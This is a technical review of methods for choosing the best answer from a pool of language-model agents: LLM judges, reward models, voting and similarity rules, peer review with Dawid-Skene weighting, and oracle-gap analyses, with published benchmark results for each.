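In November 2026 Subramanian compared 14 decision models with four language-model judges. The decision models' accuracy on JudgeBench ranged from 66.6% to 84.6%. On all five of the main tests that asked for the best of two or four responses, five of the models were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. None of the 14 matched the judges that reason before deciding, unless it had extra help.

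A system can also use both types. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its probability was high and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this method was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of questions, Jev's probabilities were high less often, so the system sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. It matched the accuracy of GPT-6 alone but saved only a quarter of the cost.

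### When checking is easier than answering

Selection looks most attractive where a judge can recognise a correct answer that it could not have produced. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a judge that has the source passage can check a quotation by searching the passage for it.

Other answers don't include such evidence. If two agents give different years for an obscure treaty, the judge needs the correct year to choose between them. If they give different solutions to a logic puzzle without showing their work, the judge may have to solve the puzzle, so checking takes about as much work as answering.

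Li and colleagues found a similar divide when they compared Jev, which doesn't reason in text, with GPT-6. The two scored within about two points of each other on tasks where the verdict was evident from the text, such as judging chat quality or checking claims that came with supporting evidence. Jev trailed by 12.9 points on code, 14.3 on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. Within code, both judges scored 99–100% when the bugs were visible, but Jev trailed by 21.4 points when the judge had to trace a program's behaviour.

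These gaps could reflect the models' size rather than their lack of reasoning. Subramanian tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that scored 65.6% on JudgeBench when it had to answer at once and 84.0% when it could reason first. The reasoning took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, versus 0.7 seconds for a decision model of the same size. On hard questions, then, much of a judge's accuracy comes from working out its own answer.

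### What outside evidence adds

If a selector has a reference answer, it can compare each response with it instead of making a harder judgment. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 solve each problem once, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with that solution. Eleven of the 14 decision models scored 90.3–93.4% on JudgeBench, about the same as the reasoning judges.

The saving grows with the number of responses, since they all share one reference. In a test with 16 responses per query, Jev with a reference ranked a correct response first for 90.8% of the questions that had a single answer, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.6 when it reasoned about each response. Jev cost half a cent per query, including the reference, and GPT-5.6 cost about eight cents.

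The system has already used a strong model to answer the question and could return that answer. Selection is worthwhile here only if the pool's response is better in some other way, such as by giving a fuller explanation.

Reference answers also mislead when a question has many good answers. On the four-way test by Malik and colleagues, 11 of the 14 decision models did worse with a reference than with a checklist. One small model, judging whether responses followed precise instructions, scored 50% with a checklist but only 28% with a reference, because a response can agree with a sample answer and still break an instruction such as avoiding the letter u.

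Source documents seem to help judges too. Li and colleagues asked three judges to detect false claims in long responses. With the source document, the judges agreed with human labels about 69% of the time. On general responses with no source, they agreed 54–56% of the time, which is close to chance, yet their average stated confidence was above 90%. The two sets contained different kinds of text, so the document may not explain the whole difference.

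Tools let a judge gather its own evidence. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a model first operates each of two competing websites, and the judge then reads the code and a record of what happened. For programs, tests can provide similar evidence.

Simpler tools could help a judge compare the Alhambra forecasts. A calculator can convert Google Assistant's 21 degrees Celsius to 69.8 Fahrenheit, which agrees with Houndify's seventy, but it cannot show that either forecast is right. To check that, the judge would need to search for a current forecast, and its verdict would be only as reliable as the page it found.

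## Can the best answer be found without labelled examples?

Reward models learn from labelled comparisons, and the most accurate prompted judges are expensive to run. Some selectors need no labels or judge because they use only how much the responses agree. A question usually has more wrong answers than right ones, so if agents make mistakes independently, their wrong answers should differ while their correct answers match.

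### Voting on answers that match exactly

A majority vote returns the most common answer, even if it has less than half the votes. Suppose three agents answer yes/no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two on another 44.1%, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other way of combining the answers does better when the agents are independent and equally accurate.

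Repeated samples from one model all have the same expected accuracy. In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 40 samples per question from Llama 2 13B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Voting raised the model's accuracy from 35% to 59%, above the 54% that the much larger Llama 2 70B scored with one attempt. However, the "agents" were mostly copies of a single model, so these gains may not carry over to a pool of different agents.

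Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) had an agent propose several next actions on a website and carry out the one it proposed most often. On one test, the success rate fell from 22.6% with one proposal per step to 15.1% with 20, likely because equivalent actions with different wording split the vote.

### Similarity when answers don't match

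For code and other free text, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vote count with a similarity score. Their method, Agent Forest, compares each response with all the others and returns the one with the highest total:

S(ri) = sum of sim(ri, rj) over every other response rj

The similarity measure is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this raised accuracy on programming problems from 67% to 73%.

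Both rules can fail when agents share a mistake. Suppose a user asks three agents when a pharmacy closes on Sunday. Agent A reads the pharmacy's website and correctly answers 4 p.m. Agents B and C both read an outdated directory and answer 6 p.m., which wins the vote two to one. If the similarity is 0.9 between B and C, 0.6 between A and B, and 0.5 between A and C, the totals are 1.1 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.4 for C. B has the highest total, so the system returns its wrong answer. A fourth agent that used the same directory would widen the margin.

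Similar wording can cause the selector to choose a wrong answer even when most answers are not wrong. Chen and colleagues asked four models which rowing club at Henley was founded in 1818. Two named Leander Club, which is correct, and two gave wrong answers. Agent Forest chose one of the wrong responses because it had the highest total similarity to the others. On a mathematics problem, it chose a response with the wrong final number, probably because much of the surrounding text resembled the other responses.

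Grouping responses more carefully by meaning may not help if they barely differ. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compared such grouping with picking the most central response, using up to 64 samples for each of 120 open-ended prompts. The two methods did equally well, because nearly all the samples for a typical prompt had the same meaning.

### Smoothie's estimate of each model's quality

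Guha, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothie*, use agreement across many queries to estimate which models are good. An embedding model converts each query and response into a vector. Let d(A, B) be the average squared distance between the vectors of models A and B, and let e(A) be A's average squared distance from the vector of the true answer. The true answer is unknown, so e(A) cannot be measured directly. But if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, then d(A, B) = e(A) + e(B). A third model, C, gives two more equations of the same form, and solving all three gives:

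e(A) = ½ × (d(A, B) + d(A, C) − d(B, C))

With more than three models, Smoothie repeats the calculation for every pair of other models and averages the resulting quality scores. A smaller e means a better model.

If the pharmacy pattern recurred on many queries, this estimate would be wrong too. Suppose the average squared distance is 10 between A and each of the others, but only 4 between B and C. The formula gives an error of 8 for A and 2 each for B and C, so the most accurate agent looks like the worst. Guha and colleagues list the assumption of independent errors among their method's limitations.

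Smoothie has two versions. Smoothie-Global calculates one score per model from all the queries and sends every query to the highest-scoring model. Smoothie-Local calculates the scores from the queries most similar to the current one; in the main tests, it used only the single nearest query. Neither version compares the models' responses to the current query with each other, which makes Smoothie closer to routing than to response selection. Guha and colleagues also built a variant that picks a model before any has answered.

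The local version scored higher than the best single model on mixed tasks. With five models of about 7 billion parameters, it averaged 75.0% on a mixture of reading, trivia and legal extraction, compared with 73.2% for the best single model and 65.4% for a random choice. With four smaller models, it scored 58.7%, compared with 52.3% for the best one.

### LLM-PeerReview

Chen and colleagues' system, LLM-PeerReview, has the models score one another's responses instead of measuring text similarity. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

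The system shuffles the four responses and arranges them in a circle. Each set of three neighbours forms a triple, which gives four overlapping triples. Each judge marks every triple twice, the second time in reverse order, which takes eight prompts. Four judges therefore need 32 prompts per query, in addition to the four calls that produced the responses. Each response appears in three triples, so it receives six marks from each judge, and the system averages these marks. The number of judging prompts is twice the square of the number of models, so a pool of 19 would need 722.

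A judge that reads one response at a time may keep giving the same mark because it has nothing to compare the response with. The triples supply a comparison, and the reversed order guards against judges that favour a position, as it does with pairs. On 200 questions from each of four datasets, marking responses in triples averaged 66.8%, compared with 59.7% for marking them singly. Marking in triples took about four times as much computing.

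The basic version averages the four judges' marks. The weighted version also estimates how each judge errs, using a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The model assumes that every response has a true mark, which nobody sees. Each judge has a table of probabilities π(m, n), the chance of giving mark n when the true mark is m. For example, a lenient judge is likely to give a 5 when the true mark is 3.

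Knowing either the true marks or the judges' errors would help to estimate the other, but both are unknown. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the two. It starts from the average marks and keeps, for each response, a probability q(k) that the true mark is k.

1. The maximisation step treats these probabilities as correct and updates the judges' tables. The overall frequency of mark k, written α(k), is the average of q(k) over all responses. For each judge, π(m, n) is the sum of q(m) over the responses that the judge marked n, divided by the sum of q(m) over all responses.
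2. The expectation step treats the tables as correct and updates the probabilities for each response. If the judges gave it marks y1, y2, y3 and y4, then q(k) is proportional to α(k) × π1(k, y1) × π2(k, y2) × π3(k, y3) × π4(k, y4).

The steps repeat until the values settle. A response's final score is its expected true mark, the sum of k × q(k). A judge's six marks can average to a fraction, such as 4.3, so the system divides that average between the two nearest whole numbers.

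An invented example shows how the weighting works. Two judges mark responses as good or bad, and half of the responses are actually good. Judge 1 marks 90% of good responses and 20% of bad ones as good. Judge 2 marks 60% of good responses and 50% of bad ones as good, so its marks carry little information. If judge 1 marks a response good and judge 2 marks it bad, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18 for good and 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 for bad. The probability that the response is good is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.05), or 78%.

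Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the judges err independently, which is doubtful. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten language-model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

### How much peer review gained

The four datasets were TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and AlpacaEval (general instructions). The first three columns give accuracy, and the AlpacaEval column gives the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini preferred to a reference answer.

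| Method | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 | 79.3 | 52.3 | 7.3 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.7 | 64.3 | 26.5 | 10.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 63.0 | 88.5 | 59.8 | 15.2 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Smoothie-Global | 63.0 | 91.5 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 60.5 |
| Smoothie-Local | 73.6 | 85.5 | 61.8 | 18.3 | 59.8 |
| Agent Forest | 70.5 | 86.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 | 60.1 |
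| LLM-PeerReview, averaged | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| LLM-PeerReview, weighted | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

The averaged version beats Qwen2.5, the best single model overall, by 4.7 points. Most of that lead comes from TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 is the weakest of the four models and peer review beats it by 14.4 points. Using Llama alone would have closed most of that gap. Compared with the best model for each dataset, peer review gains only 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.8 points. Using Llama for TriviaQA and Qwen2.5 for the other three datasets would average 65.9 without any judging.

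Chen and colleagues used 400 questions each from GSM8K and MATH, so the gains are about five questions on GSM8K and one on MATH. The weighted version does better on MATH, where it beats the best model by 1.7 points, but its overall advantage over plain averaging is only 0.4 points.

All three similarity methods average below Qwen2.5. Smoothie-Global's score on each dataset equals that of one of the models, as expected, because it picks one model for a whole dataset. On TriviaQA and MATH, its score matches that of Qwen2, which was not the best model on either. Smoothie-Global may have picked Qwen2 because its responses resembled those of Qwen2.5, a close relative, rather than because they were accurate.

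Choosing answers by similarity did better in a second test, with four models of about 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and AlpacaEval. Agent Forest, which uses this method, averaged 56.8, compared with 54.0 for the best single model. Peer review averaged 61.9. Its lead over the best model for each dataset grew to 3.8 points on TriviaQA and 10 on AlpacaEval.

A single judge can provide much of the benefit with fewer prompts. In the first pool, using Llama as the only judge gave an average of 66.4, one point less than using all four judges, and took eight prompts per query instead of 32. Llama solved only 52.3% of the MATH problems itself, but the responses it chose were right 68.8% of the time.

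LLM-PeerReview uses no labelled answers, but it does use information about each task. The researchers wrote separate judging instructions for each dataset, with scales of three, five or ten marks. The TriviaQA instructions tell the judge to look for the correct fact anywhere in the response and ignore everything else, and the mathematics instructions specify where to look for the final number. A system that receives unsorted questions from the public would need either general instructions or a way to recognise the type of task first.

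### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* is a harder test of voting, because its 15 models are much stronger and made many of the same mistakes. Their majority vote scored 84.3% on the 305 multiple-choice questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On nearly every question, though, at least one model was right.

The 15 models were about 75% accurate on average. If each had that chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, a vote would have been right more than 98% of the time. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

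Some of the errors that models shared on the hardest questions came from the questions themselves. Two questions referred to a resolution that the models had not been given, and another was about a court ruling issued after their training. Models also tended to avoid options such as "none of the above". Adding models with the same gaps would not have helped with such questions.

The study concludes that the correct answers are among the models' responses but that no unsupervised rule can pick them out. Its evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because majority voting was the only unsupervised rule it tested. Majority voting gives the weakest model, at 57.7%, as much influence as Gemini, while an unsupervised rule that estimated each model's reliability could give Gemini more.

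### Estimating reliability from agreement

If the accuracies are known, the best weights are known too. For questions with K options, Ai and colleagues show that a model with accuracy x should receive the weight

w = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

and that the system should return the answer with the highest total weight. This is optimal if the models' errors are independent. Suppose agent A in the pharmacy example is right 90% of the time and B and C 60%, with two possible answers. A's weight is 2.20, and B and C have 0.41 each, so the correct answer wins by 2.20 to 0.81.

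In that pool, A outweighs the others combined, so the weighted vote always returns A's answer and the calls to B and C are wasted. Ai and colleagues prove that a weighted vote beats each individual member unless one member outweighs the rest combined. Six agents at 60% would have a combined weight of 2.43, enough to overrule A if they all agreed.

Measuring accuracy normally requires labelled questions. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate it from unlabelled answers with a simpler form of the Dawid-Skene model. This form assumes that each AI model has a single reliability, the probability that it gives the true answer. When an AI model is wrong, it is assumed to be equally likely to give any of the other answers that the pool of models produced.

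EM again alternates between two steps. It first uses the current reliabilities to calculate the probability of each answer to each question, then sets each model's reliability to the average probability of its answers. A model's estimated reliability rises when it agrees with models already rated reliable, so the method can learn to give two strong models more weight than five weak ones.

Rozza and colleagues tested this on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple-choice, with nine small models whose accuracies ranged from 24.4% to 75.0%. They also tried sampling each model eight times and dividing its weight among its answers in proportion to how often it gave each one.

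| Method | One answer per model | Eight samples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| Weights estimated without labels | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Weights calculated from labels | 73.0% | 76.2% |

The estimated weights did about as well as weights based on labelled answers, which supports the estimation method. With one answer per model, however, neither beat the best single model, which scored 75.0%. The two-point gain required eight samples per model, and an oracle would have scored 94.3%. For multiple-choice questions, the samples came from the models' token probabilities, which took little compute. Eight samples from each of nine black-box agents would require 72 separate calls.

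Most of the weighted pool's gain over the best overall model came from the 120 GSM8K questions. That model was weak at these, and the pool beat it by 20 points. On the two largest sets of questions, the pool and the model scored within 0.2 points of each other.

### When to override the majority

With eight samples per model, the estimated weights led to a different choice from the most popular answer on 23.4% of the questions. When the correct answer was the clear favourite, the weighted pool still chose it 95.7% of the time. When at least one model had the correct answer but it wasn't the clear favourite, accuracy rose from 6.2% under a majority vote to 55.5%. Overriding the most popular answer lowered accuracy on the full test by about 2.6 points through the first group of questions and raised it by about 16 points through the second.

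Rozza and colleagues tried letting the method override the popular answer only when it was more confident in its own choice by a minimum margin, but none of the margins they tried raised accuracy. The method's probabilities are a poor way to identify doubtful cases, because its confidence averaged 99.1% while its accuracy was only 76.9%.

The size of the pool and the spread of ability within it are better guides. If all the models are about equally accurate, their weights are nearly equal and the result is close to an ordinary vote. Overriding the majority helps when several weak models can outvote a few strong ones. The researchers repeated the test on every group of three, five and seven models from their pool. On average, the weighted method was 0.7 points worse than the best member in groups of three, but 1.3 points better in groups of five and 1.8 points better in groups of seven.

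EM's estimates can also fail when the pool is small. When the researchers counted each model's eight samples as a single piece of evidence, EM failed on 58 of the 84 groups of three. It averaged 15.8% accuracy on those, well below chance, because it estimated that the models were nearly always wrong. A system can detect most such failures without labels, since the failed fits rarely chose the most popular answer. Flagging fits that chose that answer less than 40% of the time caught 54 of the 58 failures and wrongly flagged two of the other 26 groups.

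Shared errors are harder to detect. In this pool, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 10 to 12 points more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Extending the method to allow for shared errors slightly reduced accuracy. The weights still helped, but shared errors may do more harm on the Colombian law test. Under the formula from Ai and colleagues, Gemini's measured accuracy gives it a weight of about 3.4. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have a combined weight of 5.9, so they could outvote Gemini by making the same mistake.

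Estimating the weights from agreement adds another risk, because models that repeatedly make the same mistake raise one another's estimated reliability. If agents B and C consult the same outdated directory for every shop, their constant agreement will give them more weight than A, and the system will keep returning the wrong closing time.

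## How much can selection gain?

Weighing votes better cannot produce a correct answer that no agent gave, so the oracle's accuracy is the most that any selector can reach with a given pool. How close a real selector comes to that limit depends on how often it finds correct answers that the reference agent missed and how often it rejects correct answers that the reference agent gave.

### The limit for two agents

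*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* derives the limit on what selection can gain with a pool of two agents. Suppose agent A is right on a share p of the questions and agent B on a share q, where p is at least as large as q. Both are right on a share c, only A on a share d, and only B on a share r. If a system normally returns A's answer, switching to B gains the questions only B gets right, which the study calls the rescue set, but loses any it switches on that only A gets right, which form the damage set.

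A's accuracy is p = c + d and B's is q = c + r, so d − r = p − q. The damage set is therefore larger than the rescue set by the difference in accuracy between the agents. An oracle gains the whole rescue set and loses none of the damage set, so its accuracy is p + r.

The size of r depends on how far the agents' correct answers overlap. If the agents succeeded independently, B would be right on a share q of A's mistakes, and r would be q(1 − p). In practice, agents tend to be right on the same questions. The study measures this with an adjusted correlation:

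φ = (c − pq) / (q − pq)

It is 0 if the agents succeed independently and 1 if A is right on every question that B gets right. Since c = q − r, rearranging gives the sizes of both sets:

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φ)

d = r + (p − q)

Take an invented pair in which A is right 80% of the time, B is right 70% of the time, and φ is 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, the formulas give these numbers:

| Who is right | Questions |
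|---|---|
| Both agents | 630 |
| Only A | 170 |
| Only B | 70 |
| Neither | 130 |

The oracle gets 870 questions right, or 87%, which is seven points better than A. A real selector can affect the score only on the 240 questions where exactly one agent is right. If it picks the correct answer on 70% of those, it gets 168 of them and 798 overall. That is two fewer than A alone, because A is right on 170 of the 240, or about 71%. Above that break-even rate, every extra 10 points of accuracy on these questions adds 2.4 points to the overall score.

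The break-even rate is d / (r + d), which is 50% for two equally accurate agents and rises as the weaker one falls behind. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) derive a version for routers with any number of agents, and the same arithmetic applies to selectors. Let D be the share of questions that some agents get right and others get wrong, and let L be the oracle's lead over the best agent. The selector beats the best agent only if its error rate on those questions is below L/D. For the pair above, L/D is 7/24, or 29%.

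### How well the formula predicted real gains

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* tested its formula on ten open models of 20 to 31 billion parameters, which make 45 pairs. The models answered 3,000 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, which covers graduate-level subjects, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They also answered 98 digital forensics questions that required them to examine disk images and recorded network traffic with software tools. Each model answered every question 24 times, and its most common response counted as its answer to that question.

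On SuperGPQA, φ ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, so the rescue sets were only 22–52% as large as they would have been for independent models. The two most accurate models, Gemma-4-31B (69.0%) and Qwen3.6-27B (67.9%), had a φ of 0.66, which gives a rescue set of about 7.2 points and an oracle accuracy of about 76.2%.

The study combined each pair by voting and did not use a judge. The stronger model's 24 answers carried 60% of the weight and the weaker model's 40%. On average across the SuperGPQA pairs, this vote gained 33.8% of the rescue set and lost 16.5% of the damage set. Those two rates turn the formula into a prediction:

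predicted gain = 0.338 × r − 0.165 × d

For the invented pair, where r is 7 points and d is 17, it predicts a loss of 0.4 points. The study then applied the same two rates, unadjusted, to the other sets of questions.

| Questions | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of pairs | Pairs that gained |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (used to set the rates) | 0.84 | 20 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.51 | 11 of 45 |
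| Digital forensics | 0.84 | 7 of 45 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the formula put all the pairs in the right order. The formula did well on forensics, even though those questions require tools and free-text answers. Its predicted amounts were less reliable. On GPQA Diamond, they were typically off by 1.9 points, slightly worse than the 1.7 points from assuming no pair would gain or lose anything. The 45 pairs also come from only ten models, so they are not 45 independent tests.

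Calling the formula a law is therefore an overstatement. The division into rescue and damage is exact, but the two rates are averages for one voting rule, and a selector that reads the responses would have different rates. Using the formula also requires labelled questions that both models have answered. It is most useful for deciding which pairs of models are worth testing.

The actual gains were small. The most successful SuperGPQA pair gained 2.7 points, and Gemma and Qwen gained 1.5 of their possible 7.2. Forensics pairs lost 3.5 points on average because the models differed more in ability. Qwen scored 31.1% on forensics and Gemma 22.4%. Their rescue set was 2.6 points and their damage set was 11.3, so a selector would have to be right on about 81% of the questions in those two sets just to match Qwen.

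Adding a third model raised the possible gain more than the actual gain. With the best weights for each combination, the largest gain for a pair on SuperGPQA was 2.9 points out of a possible 10.9, and the largest for a trio was 3.7 out of 17.2. Both combinations consisted of weak models. The trio's accuracy was about 53%, far below the 69.0% Gemma scored alone.

### Recovered and harmed answers

The same accounting applies to a selector that reads the responses. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) generated five samples per question from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used the first as the reference. A case counts as recovered if the first sample is wrong and the selector returns a correct one, and as harmed if the reverse happens. The gain is the number of recovered cases minus the number harmed.

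Hu's main test used about 960 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with three separate pools for nearly every problem, which made 2,888 cases in all.

| Selector | Accuracy | Recovered | Harmed | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 72.33% | – | – | – |
| Smaller judge from another model family | 74.31% | 175 | 118 | 1.97 |
| Model-generated tests | 75.03% | 80 | 2 | 2.70 |
| Judge from the same model family | 75.83% | 199 | 98 | 3.50 |
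| Public tests | 80.47% | 235 | 0 | 8.14 |
| Oracle | 84.07% | 339 | 0 | 11.74 |

The better judge replaced a wrong first sample with a correct program in 199 of the 339 cases where this was possible. It also replaced 98 of the 2,089 correct first samples with wrong programs, which canceled about half of the gain. That is a harm rate of only 4.7%, but there were about six correct first samples for every recoverable case, so a one-point increase in the harm rate cancels about a six-point increase in the recovery rate.

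The public tests come with the problem and check a program on a few sample inputs. They classified 93% of the candidate programs correctly, compared with 53% for the model-generated tests. Hu treats the public tests' score as an upper bound for selectors of this kind because these tests may overlap with the hidden tests that determine the official result. Ordinary requests for programs rarely come with ready-made tests.

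Model-generated tests caused almost no harm, largely because they rarely changed the answer. At least one program passed the tests in only 36% of cases, and in the rest the system kept the first sample. The tests' overall gain was statistically indistinguishable from the better judge's. A designer who cares more about keeping good answers than about fixing bad ones might still prefer the tests.

On GPQA Diamond, both judges lowered accuracy. The first sample was right in 283 of 594 cases, and only 18 of the other 311 had a correct answer elsewhere in the pool. In 88% of the pools, all five samples chose the same option. The judge from the same family recovered 5 cases and harmed 15, lowering accuracy from 47.64% to 45.96%. The other judge recovered 6 and harmed 20, so accuracy would have fallen even if it had recovered all 18.

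This result may depend on how Hu ran the model. Its accuracy of under 48% is surprisingly low, since the related Qwen3.6-27B averaged 84.4% per attempt on the same questions in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, where the models reasoned before answering. Different settings could have produced more varied samples. Hu's practical advice, which doesn't depend on these numbers, is to label a small set of questions, measure the oracle gap, and give up on selection if the gap is too small to outweigh the likely harm.

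A more accurate baseline also gives a selector more correct answers that it can replace with wrong ones. On 750 cases from difficult MATH problems, Hu measured gains against a majority vote instead of the first sample. One judge corrected 17 of the vote's wrong answers but replaced 41 correct answers with wrong ones, while the other corrected 20 and replaced 34. A program that recognised mathematically equal answers in different notation, and then chose from the best-supported group, corrected 39 and replaced only 4, scoring 4.67 percentage points higher than the ordinary vote.

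### Having a correct answer and recognising it

Sunkaraneni and colleagues distinguish coverage from identifiability. Coverage is the chance that the pool contains a correct response. Identifiability is whether the selector has information that separates correct responses from wrong ones. Generating more responses can improve coverage but does not by itself improve identifiability.

They prove this with an extreme case. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers and all but one are correct. A model that answers at random is right 99% of the time. But a judge with no information about which answer is wrong can only guess when it compares that answer with a correct one, and a thousand more samples would not help it identify the wrong one.

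If a judge does have some information, asking it repeatedly can help. In their system, a critic first checks each of k responses m times, and the system drops any response that fails a check. A judge then compares every remaining pair r times (r here is a number of votes, not the rescue set). The majority decides each pair, and the response that wins the most pairs is the system's choice. The chance of a wrong choice is at most

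P(no correct response in the pool) + k² × (1 − β)^m × e^(−2rσ²)

Here β is the minimum chance that one check rejects a wrong response. The judge must prefer a correct response to a wrong one with probability at least ½ + σ. The second term bounds the chance that some wrong response passes all its checks and then does at least as well as a correct one in the judge's comparisons. The factor k² allows for every possible pair, so the bound is conservative.

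Repeated voting can make up for a weak judge, but it takes many votes. With eight responses, no critic and a judge that is right 60% of the time, σ is 0.1, and the formula requires 359 votes per pair to bring the second term below 5%. A judge that is right 80% of the time needs 41. Fewer votes might be enough in practice, because the bound is loose.

The bound assumes that critics never reject a correct response. If each check rejects one with probability γ, the bound grows by mγ, so too many checks can do more harm than good.

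The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. Repeated votes on the same pair must be independent, though votes on different pairs need not be. The judge must also favour the correct response in every pair, not just on average. A judge could be 60% accurate overall by always getting 60% of the pairs right and the other 40% wrong. Asking it 359 times would then give the same verdicts as asking it once.

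The researchers' own results suggest that real judges fall well short of this assumption. They varied the number of votes per pair on their pool of software fixes, without a critic. The selected fixes solved 75.48% of the tasks with one vote per pair and 76.16% with three, but only 75.89% with 15.

Repetition also cannot correct a judge that applies the wrong criterion. CommonGen requires text that includes every word in a given set. Choosing by comparison lowered the success rate on this task from 80.5% to 73.0% because the judge's preferences did not match this requirement.

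### Software fixes and the value of context

These fixes come from the SWE-bench Verified test, where choosing among eight attempts raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 67.0% to 76.4%. An oracle that always picks a correct fix when there is one would score 79.0%, so the selector achieved 78% of the possible gain. Of the tasks it still failed, 89% had no correct fix among the eight attempts, so a better selector could have solved only the other 11%.

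The 67.0% comes from a separate run. The eight attempts in the pool averaged 68.4%. Measured from that average, the selector gained 8.0 points instead of 9.4 and closed about 75% of the gap. Most of the gain came from comparing fixes in pairs, which reached 75.8% on its own. The critic added about half a point by removing fixes that failed all five of its checks.

The judge chose better when it could read more. In a second experiment, Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the same pool of fixes from Qwen3.6-27B. The judge first read only the problem report and the two fixes, then could also consult the repository, the full codebase the fixes were meant to change. With the repository, its accuracy on pairs with one correct fix rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half right. The share of tasks solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, and the share of the oracle gap recovered rose from 24% to 40%.

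The pool and its oracle stayed the same, so the improvement came from better selection. The recovery percentages are less certain, because they imply that a single attempt solved about 63% of the tasks, while elsewhere the study reports an average of 66.4% for this model's eight attempts. Starting from 66.4%, recovery would have risen from about 5% to 25%. The 2.6-point gain in solved tasks does not depend on the starting point.

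The same relation appears across subjects. On difficult MATH problems, the judge was right on about 90% of pairs, and the selector closed 85% of the gap. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 68% and 46%. The two tests used different models to produce and judge the answers, so the repository experiment is better evidence that information accounts for the difference.

A judge may be unnecessary when a program can check the answer. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, the first plan worked 59.5% of the time. A simple plan checker raised this to 99.0%, as did the full set of critics and judges, but the checker needed far less computing.

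### Pools of different models

Hu, and Sunkaraneni and colleagues, built each pool by sampling one model repeatedly. In *RE-PRESENT*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead built two pools of five different open models. Each model answered every question once in seven sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly on medicine, science and mathematics.

| Method | Models with 7–9 billion parameters | Models with 14–32 billion parameters |
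|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each set | 77.74% | 85.31% |
| LLM-Blender | 72.63% | 81.67% |
| Majority vote | 78.76% | 86.36% |
| Pooled probabilities | 80.31% | 86.67% |
| Oracle | 92.93% | 95.40% |

Pooling the probabilities was the most accurate method that used a single round of answers. It adds up the log probabilities that the five models give each option, then returns the option with the highest total. It still finished 12.6 and 8.7 points below the oracle, and it needs probabilities that many closed agents don't provide. A majority vote, which needs only the answers, finished 14.2 and 9.0 points below the oracle.

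Lucky guesses account for some of that gap, since five random guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues also looked at disputed questions, where no more than three of the five models agreed. The oracle was right on about 90% of these, but pooling was right on only 54.9% in the pool of smaller models and 53.1% in the other. They also trained a classifier to pick the most reliable model for each question, using signals such as confidence and agreement. It scored 54.7% and 52.6%, no better than pooling. The classifier mostly picked whichever model was strong overall, choosing one model for more than half of the disputed questions in each pool.

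Gathering new evidence helped more than using the existing evidence more cleverly. The researchers asked all five models each disputed question twice more, once with the options in reverse order and once with only the two leading options. Adding these results to the first round raised overall accuracy to 81.51% and 87.46%. Repeating the question unchanged helped less.

The full method again uses probabilities, but the answers alone provide part of the signal. Among the smaller models, answers to disputed questions were right 53.6% of the time if the model kept them when the options were reversed, and 27.6% if it changed them. A selector could use this with closed agents if its query budget allowed asking them again with the options reversed.

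### Comparing the gains

Selectors closed very different shares of the oracle gap in these tests. In the table below, the reference is a single attempt for pools from one model and the best member for pools of different models. The *Wavering Oracles* row covers a pool of seven models that the report has not yet described.

| Test | Pool | Method | Reference | Selected | Oracle | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
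| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, SWE-bench | 8 samples of one model | critic and paired comparisons | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Hu, LiveCodeBench | 5 samples of one model | judge from the same family | 72.3% | 75.8% | 84.1% | 30% |
| *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, SuperGPQA | 2 different models | weighted vote | 69.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% | 21% |
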